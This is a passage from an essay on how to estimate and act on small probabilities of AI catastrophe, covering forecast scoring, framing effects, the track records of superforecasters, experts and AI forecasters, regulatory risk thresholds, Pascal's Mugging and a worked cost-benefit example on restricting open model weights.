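The second forecaster has overstated the risk a hundredfold and loses about 0.0001 points on average, the same as a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 51% chance of landing heads. The logarithmic score, another common method, penalizes errors about very small chances more heavily, but the average penalty is still only about the same as for giving the coin a 57% chance.

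The Brier penalty is just as small in the other direction, when someone says 0.01% and the true probability is 1%. If the event is human extinction, the difference between those two probabilities is about 79 million expected deaths.

It also takes many cases to find out which forecaster is right. By the rule of three, rejecting the 1% forecast would take roughly 300 independent cases without a catastrophe. For a forecast about a century, that means 300 centuries. After one century without a catastrophe, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would favour the lower figure by only 50.2% to 49.8%.

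Researchers could get 300 cases sooner by pooling different events, such as floods, coups and plane crashes, and checking whether the events a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, also suggests testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the correct answers. These tests could show which forecasters estimate small probabilities well, but not whether those forecasters understand AI.

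### Percentages or odds?

People also give very different estimates of a small chance depending on the format they answer in. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, from a coin toss to a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. The median answer was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

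Both answers about extinction from all causes look unreliable. Hellman's figure of 1 in 100 million a year for an extinction-level asteroid implies a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million by 2100. The second answer is less than a tenth of that, although it was supposed to cover every cause, including asteroids. The first answer could be high simply because people rarely use percentages below 1%.

The follow-up changed both the response format and the examples, so we can't tell which one lowered the answers. The lottery-like odds in the examples may have made people think that tiny numbers were expected. Giving some people the same examples as percentages could test this.

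An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but one reader replied that a much smaller effect would still matter a lot. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% only a thousandfold, the estimate would be about 1 in 260,000.

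The way a question is framed can change experts' answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked some AI experts for the year by which a development would have, say, a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening within a set number of years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every forecasting question. These questions were about dates, so the results don't show how much framing would change an expert's estimate of a 3% chance of catastrophe.

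Morris also writes that people tend to treat very small chances as zero until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. A survey about extinction may therefore raise the estimates it is meant to measure.

### Who has been right about AI so far?

Events have settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the institute compares the forecasts with the outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the settled questions were about AI's results on hard tests. On those four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

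The same unexpectedly fast progress probably explains all four results, so they are closer to a single result with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the experts' view. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a ratio of about 65 to 1.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds a similar pattern in more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. AI researchers also made large mistakes. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their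 median date was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Anyone who relied on the superforecasters' view of AI progress should now expect faster progress, and so a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe. But on the panel's figures, even certainty about rapid progress would raise the 2% estimate for 2050 only to 5%. Justifying an estimate of 20% would require arguing that the panel is also wrong about what happens after AI becomes that capable, and results on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

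Forecasters can also be wrong about AI's capabilities and right about its effects. Todd notes that most of them expected no large changes in employment or GDP by now, and there haven't been any. This gives some support to the view that the world changes more slowly than technology does. It is weaker evidence about a sudden attack, which wouldn't have to show up in economic statistics first.

The superforecasters' caution helped them on other subjects. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate forecasters didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change, and therefore never predicts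 a catastrophe. They failed partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for trusting the superforecasters anyway. The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks, those with high estimates seemed too pessimistic in general, and the little evidence then available on track records favoured superforecasters. The last reason is weaker now that the tournament's two groups have tied. Predicting other people's opinions is also a rather indirect test of whether someone understands a danger.

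Longer records also don't settle whether specialists or generalists forecast better. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but did not have an advantage on every subject. It would be reasonable to give both groups some weight on AI, and to be suspicious of anyone who picks one group because its number is more convenient.

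### AI systems as forecasters

AI models might seem a good alternative to human forecasters because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

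The human forecasts in the ForecastBench comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome.

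Its other criticism, which matters more for catastrophes, is that some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and the forecasters can see the market price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, which is almost perfect copying. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 human and AI forecasters in August and found none that reliably beat the price, though the superforecasters' median and the best AI system came close.

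A model can sensibly forecast an election by copying a good betting-market price, but human extinction has no comparable price because no one could collect on the bet. The model can still find surveys, essays and interviews, many of them by people who disagree widely about what will happen before 2100. According to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each AIRO model searches the web for itself and lists its main sources. Readers can therefore check what it relied on, but not how much its training had already inclined it towards a certain answer.

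The models' estimate of 6% for 2050 is three times the expert panel's 2%, so it isn't simply a copy of the panel's. The higher figure may reflect something the experts missed, or training text with more writing by people who are worried. The models' agreement with one another is also weak evidence, because two companies built all four, probably from much of the same text, and a mistake in that text could affect every answer.

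AIRO asks two questions of kinds that AI forecasters have had difficulty with. When the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and Alexander reports that experts still rate them below the best superforecasters. Estimating a pathway step by step requires conditional probabilities throughout. AIRO also asks how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected, and on that assumption the models' estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

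AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress as well. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the models make the same mistake in AIRO, it could lower their estimates of catastrophe, though other errors could raise them.

The institute could test how much the models' estimates depend on published opinion by running the same questions twice, once with ordinary web access and once with every published estimate of extinction risk removed from the search results. If the estimate fell from 6% to 1%, most of it would have come from those published estimates. If it hardly changed, it might still reflect opinions in the models' training data, but it wouldn't depend on published estimates found in the search.

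## Deciding when no single number can be defended

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts, superforecasters and AI models still give different estimates of the risk. A government can sometimes decide without settling on one estimate, because it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which a precaution is worth taking.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

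Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage to a town this winter, and the town can hire a barrier for $2 million that would keep the water out. If the chance of a flood is *p*, the barrier saves *p* × $100 million on average. This is more than $2 million whenever *p* is above 2%, so the town should hire the barrier if the chance is 3% and save its money if the chance is 1%. In general, a precaution is worth taking if

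*p* > cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

| Cost | Loss | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100 million | all | 2% |
| $2 million | $1 billion | all | 0.2% |
| $2 million | $100 million | half | 4% |
| $20 million | $100 million | all | 20% |

A 1% chance of a flood is negligible in the first row but well worth acting on in the second, so whether a probability is negligible depends on the decision. The formula counts only average losses, though. A town that a flood would bankrupt might sensibly pay more than its average loss for protection, as people do when they buy insurance.

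Human extinction would be so great a loss that the threshold can be very low. If a government would spend $5 million to save one life, a $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 400,000. But if the programme removed only a millionth of the risk, the threshold would be 25%. People argue much more about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10% than about how far a given policy would reduce it, though the policy's effect can matter more.

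### Two official thresholds

Regulators in some fields have published their own thresholds. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the chance that someone living near the plant dies in an accident. That is an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal sets the same 0.1% limit for deaths from cancer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces these goals to a 1980 proposal by the commission's advisory committee. The committee also wanted to limit spending on extra safety to $5 million for each early death prevented, and to give large accidents more weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The committee discussed the loss of farmland and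 drinking water but proposed no limit for either.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *AC 25.1309-1B* defines a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. For a failure that would seriously injure or kill only a few passengers, about 1 in 10 million is acceptable. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure separately, so an airliner with 100 possible catastrophic failures could have a total risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the chance of crew errors, and it generally won't accept a calculation alone as proof of safety.

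Neither number would make sense as a limit for extinction. A risk of 1 in 2 million a year is tiny for one person living near a reactor, but if it were the chance that everyone died, it would mean about 4,000 expected deaths a year. The nuclear goal does help show how large some AI estimates are. A 1% chance of extinction over a decade is about 0.1% a year for each person on Earth, or 2,000 times the commission's goal for people living near a reactor.

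### Very small chances of vast harm

However small the probability of a loss, the formula recommends a precaution if the loss is large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The mugger then offers ten trillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is ten days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can raise the offer.

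In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen (2025) describes a person with one year to live. The devil offers ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance of getting them and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. That seems a good deal. He then offers a hundred years in exchange for 0.1% of the person's remaining chance of survival, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. It is surprisingly hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. To avoid this result, the person must either refuse at some point to accept a slightly lower chance of survival for ten times as much life, or deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better. Kosonen finds strong arguments on both sides and considers the debate unresolved.

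Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 to solve a puzzle about a coin game. The game pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. If players ignore chances below 1 in 1,000, only the first nine outcomes count and the game is worth about $9.

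Any cutoff has awkward consequences, several of which Barrington (2022) lists in *Deontological decision theory*. Whether a risk counts depends on how people describe the possibilities. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a 1% chance of extinction would be ignored if someone divided it into 1,000 pathways with a 1 in 100,000 chance each. Below the cutoff, people would also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between one death and a billion deaths at the same odds. They would refuse to bet a penny on an ignored event even if the prize were a fortune.

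Small risks also add up. If the chance of a fatal crash is 1 in 10 million per trip, someone who applied the cutoff to each trip would never wear a seatbelt, even though the risk over 50,000 trips is 0.5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt is sensible but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of an enormous payoff.

It isn't clear where the cutoff should be, either. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. An aircraft designer who used that cutoff would ignore nearly all the risks that concern the FAA.

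### Why 1% is different

An estimate of 1% doesn't raise the problem of Pascal's Mugging. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any one year. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* complains that people now use "Pascal's Mugging" for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the case for precautions doesn't depend on trillions of people who might live in the future.

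According to *the basic argument for ai safety*, a danger is credible enough to act on if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. But someone still has to show that the chance is 1%. The 1% is also the chance of developing the technology, not of extinction, so if the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.1%.

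From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes the habit of giving every unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance. The chance that 40 coins all land heads is less than one in a trillion, and it is not arrogant to say so. But coins are a poor model of a pathway, because coin flips are independent and the steps of a pathway often share a cause.

Tiny probabilities can also reappear when a person considers the effect of their own contribution. A donor who lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, but almost certainly changes nothing. A voter in a large election has a similarly small chance of changing the result, and few people think it irrational to vote.

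### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore the 1% and every other estimate of its kind. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A car insurer can estimate risk from past frequencies, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class. Some argue that past accidents and extinctions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

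A good model can sometimes replace past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining a model with past cases. They can infer how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but they can't use this to determine whether people would lose control of it.

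That leaves subjective forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster gave estimates at least 100 times apart. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think track records can show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. With a random mix of events, telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and about a trillion using the Brier score. Checking only the 1% forecasts would take a few thousand, but nobody can check that many extinction forecasts against outcomes.

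Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find such forecasts useful. They hold governments to a higher standard because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also doubt that percentages communicate much. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

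Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that verbal estimates are worse than numerical ones. People interpret phrases such as "almost certainly not" very differently, Hickman points out, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the word "negligible". Changes in a forecast can also be informative. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users raised the probability of an invasion before 2023 from 34% in December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

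Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI doom at 1 in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of doom rises to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can raise the estimate at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because readers can only catch it if the sceptic gives numbers.

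The Ukraine forecast is weaker support for estimates of extinction because it had a near deadline and events soon settled it. Hickman partly accepts this, and thinks exact estimates of doom matter less than identifying the events that would come before it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want more forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Whether an estimate of the final catastrophe adds anything useful is still disputed.

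Declining to act also assumes something about the risk. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%, a government that rejects it is acting as though the risk were lower, the precaution wouldn't work, or some other consideration mattered more. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. It's a good question, although someone can have evidence about the direction of an effect without knowing its size.

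They could appeal to the burden of proof, which they place on whoever wants the restriction. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and it isn't universal. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, must show the FAA that a design is safe before it can sell the plane.

### Planning from what is possible

In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues for planning that starts by asking what could happen and what people would do about it, rather than how likely it is. He calls this possibilism, and means it to supplement estimates of probability.

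Engineers already do something similar. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the failure wouldn't be catastrophic. Before the *Reactor Safety Study*, American regulators had no way to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. They made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of protection.

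A good forecast can also leave planners unprepared. Harford recounts how a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand wouldn't have prepared the company for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 2% still wouldn't know whether to stockpile vaccines or disconnect its power stations from the internet.

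Possibilism works well for aircraft because they have a limited number of parts and a backup is often affordable. But people can imagine an unlimited number of catastrophes and can't prepare for all of them.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome frightens people, they concentrate on how bad it would be and almost ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a penalty. When the penalty was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for the 1% chance and $18 for the 99% chance. When it was a painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10. A government that reacted to extinction risks in this way would spend almost as much on an unlikely one as on a likely one.

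Clarke and Sunstein disagree less than it might seem. Planners can start thinking through a disaster without knowing its probability, because doing so costs little and may turn up a cheap precaution. But they need at least a rough idea of the probability before they spend a great deal of money.

### Four ways to decide about open models

Restricting open AI models is one of the burdensome policies Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run a model, study it or remove its safeguards.

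Suppose a government is considering a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. It fears that someone will use one to cause an epidemic that kills 10 million people. At $5 million a life, the loss would be $50 trillion. The ban would halve the risk but cost $50 billion a year in lost research and products. The government could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, which would cost $200 million a year and remove a fifth of whatever risk remained. All these figures are invented. The table gives the expected loss from the epidemic plus the cost of the policy, in billions of dollars a year:

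| Annual chance of the epidemic without either policy | Neither | Ban | Screening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 52.5 | 4.2 | 52.2 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| 1% | 500 | 300 | 400.2 | 250.2 |

**Expected loss.** The government averages the estimates and picks the policy with the lowest total expected loss. If it thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%, and it should adopt both policies. If it gives the higher estimate only a 10% chance of being right, the average is about 0.11%, and it should adopt screening alone. This method always produces an answer, but here the answer depends on how much weight to give the most worried experts, which is what people couldn't agree on.

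**Ranges of probability.** Supporters of imprecise probabilities think that a person with little evidence should keep the whole range, here 0.01% to 1%, instead of averaging it. Screening beats doing nothing throughout the range, so the government should adopt it. Adding the ban is better at 1% but worse at 0.01%, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to add it. One way to decide is to choose the policy with the lowest total in its worst case, which means adopting both screening and the ban. But this rule uses only the top of the range, so a single forecaster's high estimate could change the policy. If the highest estimate were 0.1%, the rule would reject the ban.

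The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a moderate version of the precautionary principle: when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions would require developers to prove that an AI model is safe before they publish it. There is a good argument for at least delaying publication while people test the model, because a government can lift a ban later but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

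Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid the precautions too. A ban on open models might stop outside researchers from finding dangerous flaws and could leave a few companies in control of the technology. If the ban made the epidemic even slightly more likely, it would be a mistake at every probability in the table. Sunstein still supports special precautions against catastrophes, as long as governments account for their cost and the new dangers they create.

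**Measures worthwhile across the range of estimates.** Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit many estimates and help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Screening nearly meets this standard, because it is worth its cost at any probability above 0.002%, a fifth of the lowest estimate. It would also help stop people who planned an attack without AI. Everyone in the dispute could support it without agreeing on a number.

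But a policy that everyone can support may not be enough. If the chance of an epidemic is 1% a year, screening still leaves an expected loss of $400 billion. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether policies should work well even if the risk turns out to be high. With screening in place, the ban is worthwhile if the annual chance of an epidemic is above 0.25%, so the government needs to find out whether the risk is that high and whether a ban would halve it. It can start screening while it investigates, and ask developers to hold back the weights of their most capable models until it has an answer.
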